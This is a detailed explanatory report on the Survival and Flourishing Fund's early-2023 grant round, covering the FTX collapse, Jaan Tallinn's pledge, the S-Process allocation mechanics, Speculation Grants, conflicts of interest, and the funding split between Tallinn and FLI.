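# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Grant Round of Early 2023

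## The fund, its main donor and the loss of FTX money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants to groups that work on humanity's long-term prospects, especially on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. In the first half of 2023, SFF ran a grant round called SFF-2023-H1. The round produced about $20.5 million in grant recommendations, twice SFF's estimate and about twice the total of any earlier round.

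Two things had happened shortly before. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a philanthropic fund that had become a major donor to AI safety within a year went with it. At the end of that month the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a subject of general conversation. Either event could have made the round bigger, though by different routes. FTX's failure left existing projects without money they had counted on, while ChatGPT may have changed how urgent the work looked to the people giving. (It is also possible that neither mattered much and the main donor simply chose to give more.)

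The people who run the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) call it a "virtual fund". They collect applications and find independent assessors to evaluate them, and donors then decide where their money goes. SFF began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to human survival. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, who has remained SFF's largest donor. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support while BERI was handing off its role in Tallinn's grants to other charities. Critch also helped design the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), which turns assessors' numerical judgements into grant amounts.

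Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor. He was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa, according to a biography from a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, 2023). He also co-founded two organizations that study or campaign on catastrophic risk. One of them, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was the round's second funder. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat from AI.

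### A pledge tied to the price of ether

In 2020 Tallinn publicly pledged, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, to give each year from 2020 to 2024 at least 20,000 times that year's lowest dollar price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. He has reported the results in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* and in the overviews for 2021 through 2024. He counts "endpoint grants", meaning money that reaches the organizations doing the work and does not stop at another grantmaker.

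| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum commitment | Endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not stated | about half of what he gave | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

Because the formula uses ether's lowest price of the year, the price on the first day of 2023 capped what Tallinn would owe for that year, and a later rally could not raise it. His final commitment for 2023 was $3.9 million higher than for 2022, a rise of about a fifth. That increase was much too small to force a doubling of SFF's round, and anything Tallinn gave beyond his commitment was voluntary.

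Tallinn had also considered the opposite problem, having more to give than SFF could distribute. In his overview for 2021, posted in April 2022, he mentioned a large charitable project that he might count towards a later year's commitment. He thought this likely if the ether price held, because the S-Process alone could not handle that much money. The price fell, and in 2022 he exceeded his minimum by only about $3 million.

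### What FTX had given and promised

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its main source of money was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. By June 2022 the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), a Reuters report based on archived snapshots of the fund's deleted website. Of these, 76 were for AI and totalled about $20 million. The fund had spent more on preventing pandemics and other biological disasters, and still more on effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. By 1 September the total had reached $160 million (Fortune, 2022).

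The Future Fund mattered a good deal to this small field, since its roughly $20 million for AI in about four months was close to the total of SFF's whole round a year later. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure, a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. But $500 million of that was a stake in one company, Anthropic, which builds AI models, leaving about $30 million for all the others.

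The FTX Future Fund's leaders resigned as FTX collapsed. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates their open letter to 10 November 2022, while Howcroft dates it to 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. In the letter, the leaders wrote that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had committed to. The amount is less certain than the totals above. Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* puts it at about $90 million, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. If that is right, the unpaid commitments equalled more than half of everything the fund had awarded across all causes by September.

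Korbinian Kettnaker, for example, had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant that had not arrived when FTX failed. The college gave Kettnaker until 31 January to find other money, and Kettnaker left on 1 February.

Grantees who had already received their money worried that they might have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, in this case since mid-August 2022. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action, but did not name the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted, told Howcroft in April that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. However, FTX had two years from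 the filing to bring such claims, and some recipients felt they should return money that might have come from fraud even if nobody forced them to. A group in this position could have cash in the bank but be unwilling to spend it on salaries. The damage to the field was therefore larger than the total of promised grants that went unpaid, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

### How other funders reacted

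The largest remaining donor to this kind of work was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had no money in FTX, but within days of FTX's collapse it paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, which focus on the far future and include AI risk, biosecurity and building up the effective altruism community. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explains that if FTX's grantees now came to Open Philanthropy, it would have many more proposals to choose from and would have to reject a larger share of them. Its capital had also shrunk over the year, partly because Meta's stock had fallen, while the community asking for grants kept growing.

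Readers of that post disagreed about whether a higher bar was the right response. One argued for spending much more over the following year or so, and another pointed out that the Future Fund's staff had already selected these projects. On this view, the people and ideas remained and only the money was gone, so an extra dollar should now do unusually much good. A commenter replied that FTX's approval did not guarantee quality, and that a three-month grant to let people wind down and find other work might be a better use of funds than a rescue. SFF assessors who accepted the argument for spending more would have found more applicants worth funding than in an ordinary year.

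Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from people whose Future Fund money had never come and from those who wanted to set received money aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy warned that it would hold applicants to the new, higher standard and that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. It later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individual grantees move on to other work, a sum that excludes its support for affected organizations. Nonlinear, a small group that supports AI safety projects, had announced emergency funding on 13 November. Open Philanthropy had hoped to end its pause within a month or so, but the pause lasted until 30 January 2023.

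### Money and attention in early 2023

The evidence from early 2023 mostly suggests that SFF's round was not part of a wave of donations to AI safety brought on by ChatGPT. Public attention had grown a great deal by then, but grantmakers were describing a shortage of funding.

The best record comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that supports many individual AI safety researchers. Its managers reported both their application numbers and their standards, so readers can distinguish the demand for money from the supply. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022 the managers raised their bar because less money was available for long-term projects overall. By the new standard, they would have refused 28% of the grants they had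 made earlier in 2022. In July 2023 they had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending.

Public excitement about ChatGPT cannot explain the doubling of applications between 2021 and 2022, because almost all of that increase came before ChatGPT's release. It could explain the later rise from 69 to 90, but the loss of FTX money could explain it equally well, since researchers who had lost a Future Fund grant had to apply elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote in the same report that the prominence of AI risk could still ease the shortfall by attracting new donors.

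Estimates for the whole field are rougher. In July 2023 Stephen McAleese projected that the major funders connected with effective altruism would give about 30% less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. Half the year still remained, and the projection probably underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. It also excludes government funding, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and university research, which McAleese conservatively guessed at $1 million a year. Some grantmakers record a three-year grant in one year while others spread it over three, which can change yearly totals even if recipients get the same amount. The projected decline seems more reliable than the 30% figure.

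Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, more than in any year before, and planned to give somewhat more in 2023. Most of that went to other causes, but a donor of this size could offset a good part of the lost FTX money by shifting its priorities. More money did come in later years. Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) staff expect to distribute $63.64 million from their 2026 main round, to which Moskovitz contributed alongside Tallinn. That is about three times the 2023 round, though one fund's total doesn't measure funding across the field. SFF had estimated $14 million to $28 million for the 2026 round. The expected total is more than twice the top of that estimate, which makes the 2023 round's overshoot a little less remarkable.

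### SFF's emergency response

When FTX failed, SFF already had a way to make quick grants, called Speculation Grants, which volunteers with budgets from SFF can approve before a main round ends. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of the first of these volunteers, with a starting budget of $200,000 (Aaronson 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*). After the collapse, Tallinn doubled the Speculation Grant budgets, citing the extraordinary need. In a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many affected grantees were looking for help, the Survival and Flourishing Fund put the combined budget of its roughly 20 volunteers at about $10 million, up from $4 million at the start of the program. Doubling $4 million gives only $8 million, so something else had also increased the total, possibly the program's rule that lets a volunteer's budget grow with the results of earlier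 grants.

This $5 million or so may not have been new money for the field. One forum commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, the budget of the main round was not going up. On this reading, Tallinn was bringing forward a larger part of the next round's money to when people were desperate for it, and later payments would be smaller to match. Nothing suggests the commenter spoke for Tallinn, but SFF's own forecast is consistent with this. The *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the round would distribute about $10 million. In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed and with ChatGPT already famous, SFF was therefore not publicly expecting an unusual round. Either something changed between then and the end of April, or the estimate was never a very serious one.

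Anyone who applied on time did so after ChatGPT's release but before OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and before FLI published its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. SFF accepted late applications, though its assessors did not have to look at them. GPT-4 and the letter could therefore do little to change who applied, but they could still influence how much the assessors and donors wanted to give, since those decisions were not due until late April.

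| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–11 November 2022 | The FTX Future Fund's leaders resign; FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Last day for the round's applicants to request a Speculation Grant |
| 30 January 2023 | Applications to the round fall due; Open Philanthropy ends its pause on the same day |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; SFF's target date for paying out most of the expedited grants |
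| 22 March 2023 | FLI publishes its pause letter, with Tallinn among the signatories |
| By 30 April 2023 | SFF publishes the round's grants |

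## How six recommenders and two funders set the grants

Applications closed at the end of January 2023, and SFF aimed to distribute the money by the end of May. In those four months, six people, whom SFF calls recommenders, judged the applications on behalf of the round's two funders, Tallinn and FLI. Each recommender estimated how much good successive amounts of money would do at each applicant, software turned the estimates into a draft set of grants, and the funders decided how far to rely on each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) outlines this procedure, the S-Process, only briefly, so much of the detail comes from people who took part in other rounds.

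Three recommenders let SFF publish their names, and the other three stayed anonymous. Olle Häggström was a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued since 2008 that capable AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves.

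### From an application to a value curve

Organizations applied through a single online form. Those that applied a week early could also request a Speculation Grant, an advance on whatever the main round might give them.

The recommenders then gave every application a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve falls as the applicant receives more, since most groups pay for their most useful work first. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served as a recommender in the second half of 2021, explains how this worked then in *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He had three settings for each applicant: the value of its first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. By default the curve was a straight line. If the first dollar is worth v and money stops being useful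 at L dollars, the next dollar after the applicant has received x is worth

v × (1 − x/L).

If an applicant could use up to $1 million, the dollar after its first $500,000 would therefore be worth half as much as its first dollar. If it could use only $100,000, the dollar after its first $90,000 would be worth a tenth as much as the first. SFF was planning to let recommenders draw any falling curve, so those in 2023 may have had more freedom. The list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round.

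### Taking turns

To turn the curves into grants, the software gives each recommender some money, and they take turns spending it in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. Each step goes wherever that recommender's curve is highest, after counting money other recommenders have already given.

Suppose there are two recommenders, A and B, and three applicants, X, Y and Z. Each recommender has $100,000 to allocate in steps of $50,000, and A goes first. They value the successive steps as follows:

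| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| A on Y | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A on Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B on Y | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B on Z | 9 | 3 | 1 |

A starts by choosing X, at a value of 10, and B chooses Z, at 9. A then chooses a second step for X (6) over a first step for Y (4), and B chooses a first step for Y (5) over a second for Z (3). X ends up with $100,000, and Y and Z with $50,000 each. The result would be the same if B went first.

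Suppose instead that the software averaged the two sets of values before allocating money. The four best steps would be the first for X (5.5), the first for Y and the first for Z (4.5 each), and the second for Y (3.5). Y would get $100,000 and X only $50,000, with Z unchanged. Averaging would move X's second $50,000, which A values at 6 and B at nothing, to Y, which both like moderately well.

The S-Process is designed to favor X. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that it should generally fund what at least one recommender is excited about, rather than reflect the group's average opinion. One argument for this is that an unusual project might persuade only the person who understands it. Taking turns also works when recommenders use different scales, since A's 10 may not mean the same as B's 10. If B multiplied every number by ten, averaging would leave X with nothing, but turn-taking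 would produce the same grants because the software compares each recommender's values only with each other.

The weakness is that the software would treat B's zero for X the same way whether B considered more money for X a waste or thought X was making the world worse. Mowshowitz worried about this a lot, since any one of the six recommenders could fund something the rest thought harmful. He suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone could see. He also suggested first paying for whatever most of them would have funded anyway, so that nobody had to use their own share on it.

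### Discussion and the funders' decisions

The recommenders next discussed their evaluations. They chose topics by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic that seems worth the time. They updated their curves after the discussions, and their numbers became final at the end of the last meeting. In 2021 the recommenders held three main meetings and an optional extra one, each lasting hours. Mowshowitz recalls that the group increasingly concentrated on changes that could still affect where the money went.

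The funders also had curves, which showed how much they valued sending the next dollar through each recommender. In the example, a funder who moved $50,000 from A to B would give A one turn and B three. X would then get $50,000, Z $50,000 and Y $100,000, the same grants that averaging would have produced. In late 2021, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, not counting money held for later. SFF's announcement for early 2023 doesn't include these figures, so each recommender's influence on that round is unknown.

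Finally, the funders could adjust the amounts. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, later explained to Austin Chen of the grantmaking platform Manifund why the funders go last (Chen, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*). By then they can see which recommenders reasoned well, and they can look for gaming, such as a recommender ranking a popular applicant low because somebody else will probably fund it. They can also see which grants another million dollars would fund before they commit it.

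Habryka was describing the system in general, and the 2023 software may have worked somewhat differently. But if the funders saw something similar that spring, SFF's estimate of $10 million was not a cap, because a funder who liked the grants just beyond it could keep giving. Stronger applications, or a funder who had come to see AI as more urgent, could then have doubled the round without anyone deciding in advance to double it.

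### How SFF deducted Speculation Grants

Some applicants had received part of their money well before this, through advances called speculation grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) stresses in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* that each volunteer who approves these grants decides alone, and that a grant may not match SFF's long-term vision. Early speculation grants included $20,000 for a cave exploration society and $30,000 for a mathematics circle in Oregon. For the 2023 round, SFF limited each advance to $200,000 per approving volunteer and promised most decisions by 7 February.

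SFF counts the advance against the main grant. If an applicant has received $Y early and the round recommends $Z, SFF later recommends a further max(0, Z − Y). The applicant ends up with whichever amount is larger and never has to return anything. Eleven entries in the round's results include such a grant:

| Recipient | Speculation Grant | Round's recommendation | Still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
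| AI Objectives Institute | $140,000 | $492,000 | $352,000 |
| BERI-CHAI Collaboration | $150,000 | $631,000 | $481,000 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, AI Governance Project | $155,000 | $291,000 | $136,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $315,000 | $116,000 | $0 |
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | $401,000 | $700,000 | $299,000 |
| FAR AI | $170,000 | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 |
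| FAR AI Labs | $380,000 | $1,063,000 | $683,000 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $75,000 | $379,000 | $304,000 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems | $200,000 | $460,000 | $260,000 |
| Topos Institute | $69,000 | $69,000 | $0 |
| Roman Yampolskiy's research group, University of Louisville | $115,000 | $274,000 | $159,000 |

The advances total $2.17 million. Only GovAI's exceeded the round's recommendation, by $199,000, so the other $1.97 million is already included in the round's $20.5 million. The total is less than a third of the volunteers' combined budget after Tallinn doubled it. The volunteers may have spent more on groups outside this list, but the round's grantees received little of their money early.

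A volunteer's budget depends on how the main round's recommenders later judge their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's page *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, gives the example of Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and spends $50,000 of it on one grant. The next round's recommenders judge that this grant did as much good as 33,000 of the most valuable dollars in the round. Tallinn has chosen to pay back three dollars for each of those, so SFF adds $99,000 to Alice's remaining $150,000, for a new budget of $249,000. If Alice is also a recommender, SFF leaves Alice's own values out of the calculation. This gives volunteers a reason to choose carefully, but SFF is rewarding agreement with the recommenders a few months later, which is not quite the same as rewarding grants that turn out well.

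### Too little time, and reasons to ask for more

Mowshowitz's account is the most detailed by a recommender, but it covers the $9.6 million round of late 2021 and doesn't directly describe the people or grants of 2023. His main complaint was lack of time. Recommenders investigated only some of the applicants, usually with one person spending few hours on each. A number of six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little investigation, and recommenders relied on existing reputations instead. He would have hired assistants to look into every organization before the recommenders started.

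Habryka would instead let recommenders specialize. In the conversation with Chen, he calls it insane that SFF wants every recommender to read every application. SFF's rule has some merit, because an applicant needs only one enthusiast, and a recommender who skipped the application might have been that person. But the rule also leaves recommenders, who were already short of time, with less time for each application.

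The value curves also favor applicants who ask for a lot. Under the straight-line default, an organization that can plausibly describe uses for $1 million will find it easier to get $100,000 than one that needs exactly $100,000. Mowshowitz regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, and thought this was partly because its request was reasonable. Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve, but he thought they had not come close to correcting fully. Applicants also benefited from having a conventional story about impact and knowing people the recommenders knew. He wrote publicly about these incentives partly so that outsiders would know them too.

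Grants could depend heavily on who the recommenders were. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, got $137,000 in early 2021 and nothing later that year, when Mowshowitz talked to its staff and concluded that their work did not fit SFF's purpose. It then got $261,000 in early 2022 and $315,000 in the 2023 round. The recommenders had changed by then, though its applications may have changed too. The AI Objectives Institute, however, received $485,000 in 2021 even though Mowshowitz considered its work harmful and strongly objected.

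Part of his account probably does not apply to 2023. In 2021, before FTX failed, he thought SFF had too much money for the applicants it attracted, and that any single recommender given the whole sum would have returned a substantial part. He writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that he saw lots of great opportunities when he served again in 2024.

Recommenders in early 2023 could publicly disendorse a grant, which SFF would have marked with an asterisk, but no grant received one. This is weak evidence that every recommender approved of every grant, because some might have stayed silent to keep the peace. Recommenders in 2021 initially had a stronger power, since any one of them could keep a grant off the public list by objecting. They unanimously gave it up because not using it would have looked like an endorsement.

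### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who ran or advised SFF had ties to groups it funded. According to SFF, Habryka and Critch designed the Speculation Grants system together. Habryka also led Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone received $1,733,000 in the round. Habryka and Beth Barnes were both recommenders in late 2021. By 2023, Barnes led the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which got the round's largest grant, $3,247,000.

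SFF's website describes Critch's ties to charities that received grants. He now volunteers as president of BERI, the receiving charity for two grants totalling $1,153,000. One of them supported BERI's collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Critch has worked as a researcher. He also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, the receiving charity for Lightcone's grant. SFF records that in early 2021 the S-Process recommended $898,000 for Critch's own work at CHAI. Yampolskiy, whose research group received a Speculation Grant in the round, is on the 2025 list of volunteers who approve such grants, though that list does not show who was serving in 2023.

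The recommenders have rules for conflicts of interest. In 2021 they declared their conflicts and voted on them, and a recommender with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but not fund it. A connection could therefore hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz, who wrote regularly on LessWrong, had to stand aside from Lightcone's application and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. He also found that standing aside mattered less than one might expect, because any other recommender could still fund the applicant. These rules apply to recommenders, but Critch's and Habryka's influence came largely from designing the system.

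The two funders were not fully independent of each other either, since Tallinn had co-founded FLI. FLI had also received $640,000 through the S-Process in 2019 and 2020, some of it from Tallinn. Funders may also make grants that the process did not recommend. Tallinn did so in the second half of 2023, with $1 million of his own money for the research group of Max Tegmark, another FLI co-founder, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The process had recommended $223,000 in that round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published both figures.

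Outsiders can't check the recommenders in the same way. Three of the six are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of those three worked for an applicant, and the 2023 announcement doesn't list who stood aside from which application. Anonymity may make it easier to judge friends and colleagues frankly in such a small field, and the funders know who everyone is. SFF also lets recommenders publish their own numbers if they protect the applicants' privacy and the other recommenders' anonymity.

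## What the grant lists and donors' accounts show

SFF's results page for the round lists 30 grants to 29 recipients (FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, appears twice). They add up to $20,541,000, but SFF has published two other totals. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the round at $21 million, against an estimate of $10 million. The master list of past grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund website comes to $20,081,000 for the same round. Two organizations account for the differences:

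| Grants counted | Total |
|---|---|
| The 29 grants on the master list | $20,081,000 |
| Those 29 plus $460,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | $20,541,000 |
| All 30, plus the $199,000 by which GovAI's Speculation Grant exceeded its recommendation | $20,740,000 |

The lowest total almost certainly comes from an early version of the results. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023), posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 April 2023, contains a copy of the list that has 29 grants, lacks PIBBSS and adds up to the same $20,081,000. The copy also lacks the Speculation Grants to GovAI and the AI Objectives Institute, so SFF must have edited its page later without adding PIBBSS to the master list.

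The best figure is therefore $20.5 million for what the recommenders and funders chose, and $20.7 million for the money involved, counting GovAI's larger advance. Both round to SFF's $21 million, while the April list's total rounds to $20 million.

### The round beside SFF's other rounds

SFF publishes an estimate before each round. The last column below shows the total divided by the estimate, or by its midpoint where SFF gave a range.

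| Round | Estimate (millions) | Total (millions) | Total ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | $9–10 | $9.8 | 1.03 |
| Late 2021 | $8–12 | $9.6 | 0.96 |
| Early 2022 | $5–10 | $8.1 | 1.08 |
| Late 2022 | $8 | $10 | 1.25 |
| Early 2023 | $10 | $21 | 2.10 |
| Late 2023 | $9–21 | $21.29 | 1.42 |
| 2024 | $5–15 | $19.86 | 1.99 |
| 2025 | $10–20 | $34.92 | 2.33 |
| 2026 main round | $14–28 | $63.64 | 3.03 |

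The master list gives $8.7 million and $9.5 million for the two 2022 rounds, instead of $8.1 million and $10 million. The year's totals are nearly the same, so the two records may assign some grants to different rounds. In both records, the early 2023 round was about twice as large as the largest earlier round.

The later rounds are harder to compare. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the late 2023 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program with its own recommenders and with Tallinn as its largest funder. The two programs ran at the same time and had similar applicants. Lightspeed settled its grants first, and SFF took them into account to avoid accidentally giving anyone too much. SFF's own process recommended only $9.16 million, but Lightspeed had already funded some of the work SFF's funders would have considered, so the low figure isn't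 good evidence that they had lost interest. Another $2.51 million of the total came from Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations and from Tallinn's direct gift to Tegmark's group at MIT.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $9.7 million in matching pledges, which organizations can collect only if other donors also give. Moskovitz and Tallinn both funded the 2026 main round.

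SFF held two rounds a year through 2023 but only one main round in 2024, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts at $19.86 million. By calendar year, SFF's rounds distributed about $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 (with Lightspeed) and $24 million in 2024, including a separate $4.1 million round for hardware safeguards. The yearly total thus fell by more than 40% from 2023 to 2024, though SFF's giving appears to level off after early 2023 if only single rounds are compared.

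### How much each funder paid

The master list credits every grant in the round to Tallinn, which can't be right, because FLI lists some of the same grants as its own. In November 2023, Vipul Naik asked in a comment on Austin's post why SFF hadn't published the split between the two donors. Naik thought the split could be worked out by comparing their records, and most of it can be.

The largest grant, $3,247,000, went to ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. A reader of Tallinn's overview for 2023 posted a list of Tallinn's ten largest donations that year, which includes $1,846,000 for ARC Evals. Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records a grant of $1,401,000 to the same team. Together, the two amounts equal the grant SFF announced.

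Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* lists 16 grants to organizations. Nine went to groups that were also in the round:

| Recipient | Round's recommendation | Left after Speculation Grant | FLI's 2023 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | $3,247,000 | $3,247,000 | $1,401,000 |
| FAR AI (general support) | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 | $1,858,000 |
| BERI-CHAI Collaboration | $631,000 | $481,000 | $481,000 |
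| University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory | $380,000 | $380,000 | $380,000 |
| Ought | $358,000 | $358,000 | $358,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | $1,098,000 | $500,000 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | $300,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $492,000 | $352,000 | $500,000 |

For FAR AI and the BERI-CHAI Collaboration, FLI's grant equals what the round still owed after SFF deducted the Speculation Grant. Both matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. FLI also paid all of the Chicago, Ought and Center for AI Safety grants. Together with its part of ARC Evals, these grants total exactly $4,500,000. The round sum suggests that FLI had set a budget, and the strangely small $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety may be what was left at the end. This is a guess, but the center could evidently use more,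 since it got $893,000 from Tallinn in the next round.

FLI probably paid $500,000 of Redwood Research's grant too, which would bring FLI's total to $5 million. Redwood's full $1,098,000 is not among Tallinn's ten largest donations of 2023, the smallest of which was $909,000, so he did not pay it all in one donation. The $598,000 left after FLI's grant would have been too small to make the list.

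FLI's other two grants are less clear. It gave the Collective Intelligence Project exactly half of what the round recommended, but for a particular project, while SFF's grant was for general support. FLI's grant to the AI Objectives Institute was also for particular projects and exceeded the round's recommendation, so FLI probably decided on it separately. FLI also gave $600,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for an AI policy program housed partly at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), and the round gave $522,000 to BERI for its collaboration with that center. The amounts and recipients differ, so these are probably separate grants as well.

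FLI's share was therefore at least $4.5 million and most likely about $5 million, or 24% of the money in the round. Counting as much of each doubtful grant as possible would raise it to about $6 million. Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* shows only some of that year's grants, so FLI could in principle have paid for others. But the 16 grants in its annual report add up to $8.6 million of the $9.9 million it spent on grantmaking, and the remaining $1.3 million also had to help pay for fellowships and research on nuclear war.

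The rest came from Tallinn, most likely about $15.7 million if his money also covered the Speculation Grants. His ten largest donations include his part of the ARC Evals grant and the full amounts for Lightcone Infrastructure, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Manifold Markets and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). These five total $7.3 million. The other $8.4 million is attributed to him by subtraction, because SFF named only two funders.

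### Where the extra money came from

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), Tallinn was the only funder of the late 2022 round, which distributed about $10 million. The early 2023 round was $10.7 million larger. About $5 million of the increase came from FLI and $5.7 million from Tallinn.

In that sense FLI's arrival accounts for almost half of the growth, but it may have caused much less of it. The funders made the final adjustments, so Tallinn could have paid for all of ARC Evals or FAR AI himself if FLI had not taken part. If he would have done so, FLI's money changed who paid but not the total.

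What happened later that year also counts against FLI as the main cause. For the late 2023 round, SFF published FLI's grants in a separate column, and there are only four, worth $1.5 million. If FLI had been the main reason for the doubling, the total should have fallen by several million dollars. It stayed at about $21 million with Lightspeed included, and Tallinn's part rose to about $19.7 million. (Lightspeed also funded many small projects by individuals, so the two halves of the year aren't exactly alike.)

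It's unclear whether SFF had expected FLI's money. The call for applications named only Tallinn but described him as the "largest" funder, which suggests that SFF thought there might be another. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023), for the second half of the year, named FLI. If the $10 million estimate for early 2023 left FLI out, Tallinn alone exceeded it by more than half. If it included $5 million from FLI, he gave about three times what SFF expected from him.

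FLI did not need new donors to join the round. Its income in 2023 was only about $625,000, but it spent $16.3 million, drawing the rest from its endowment. Much of the endowment came from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, so FLI could have paid for these grants before ChatGPT existed. It may still have decided to spend faster because of ChatGPT or the loss of FTX money, and it called the field "extremely under-resourced" in its annual report. Tallinn, who sat on FLI's board, may also have had some influence.

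### What Tallinn's pledge and SFF's estimates can explain

Tallinn gave $44 million in 2023, $21 million more than the year before. His pledge explains very little of that increase, because he could have met it by giving $0.8 million more.

He also doesn't seem to have moved money to SFF from his other giving. Grants through SFF's rounds, including Lightspeed, made up about four-fifths of his giving in both 2022 and 2023, so they grew roughly in line with the rest. Some payments may fall in a different year from the round that recommended them.

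Tallinn may have been able to afford more. Ether's yearly low rose by about three-quarters between 2023 and 2024, so if he still held a lot of it, he was probably getting richer during 2023. Yearly lows don't show how much of the rise had happened by April, when SFF published the grants.

SFF's habit of exceeding its estimates is not enough to explain the early 2023 total. The 2025 and 2026 totals make that explanation look more plausible, but those rounds came later. In the seven rounds before early 2023, SFF exceeded the top of its estimate four times, once by only $10,000 and never by more than a quarter. A similar overshoot in early 2023 would have produced $12.5 million at most. The earlier overshoots look larger when measured from the midpoints of SFF's ranges, up to 58% in early 2020, but that round was less than $2 million. The same percentage in early 2023 would have produced about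 $16 million, still well short of the actual total.

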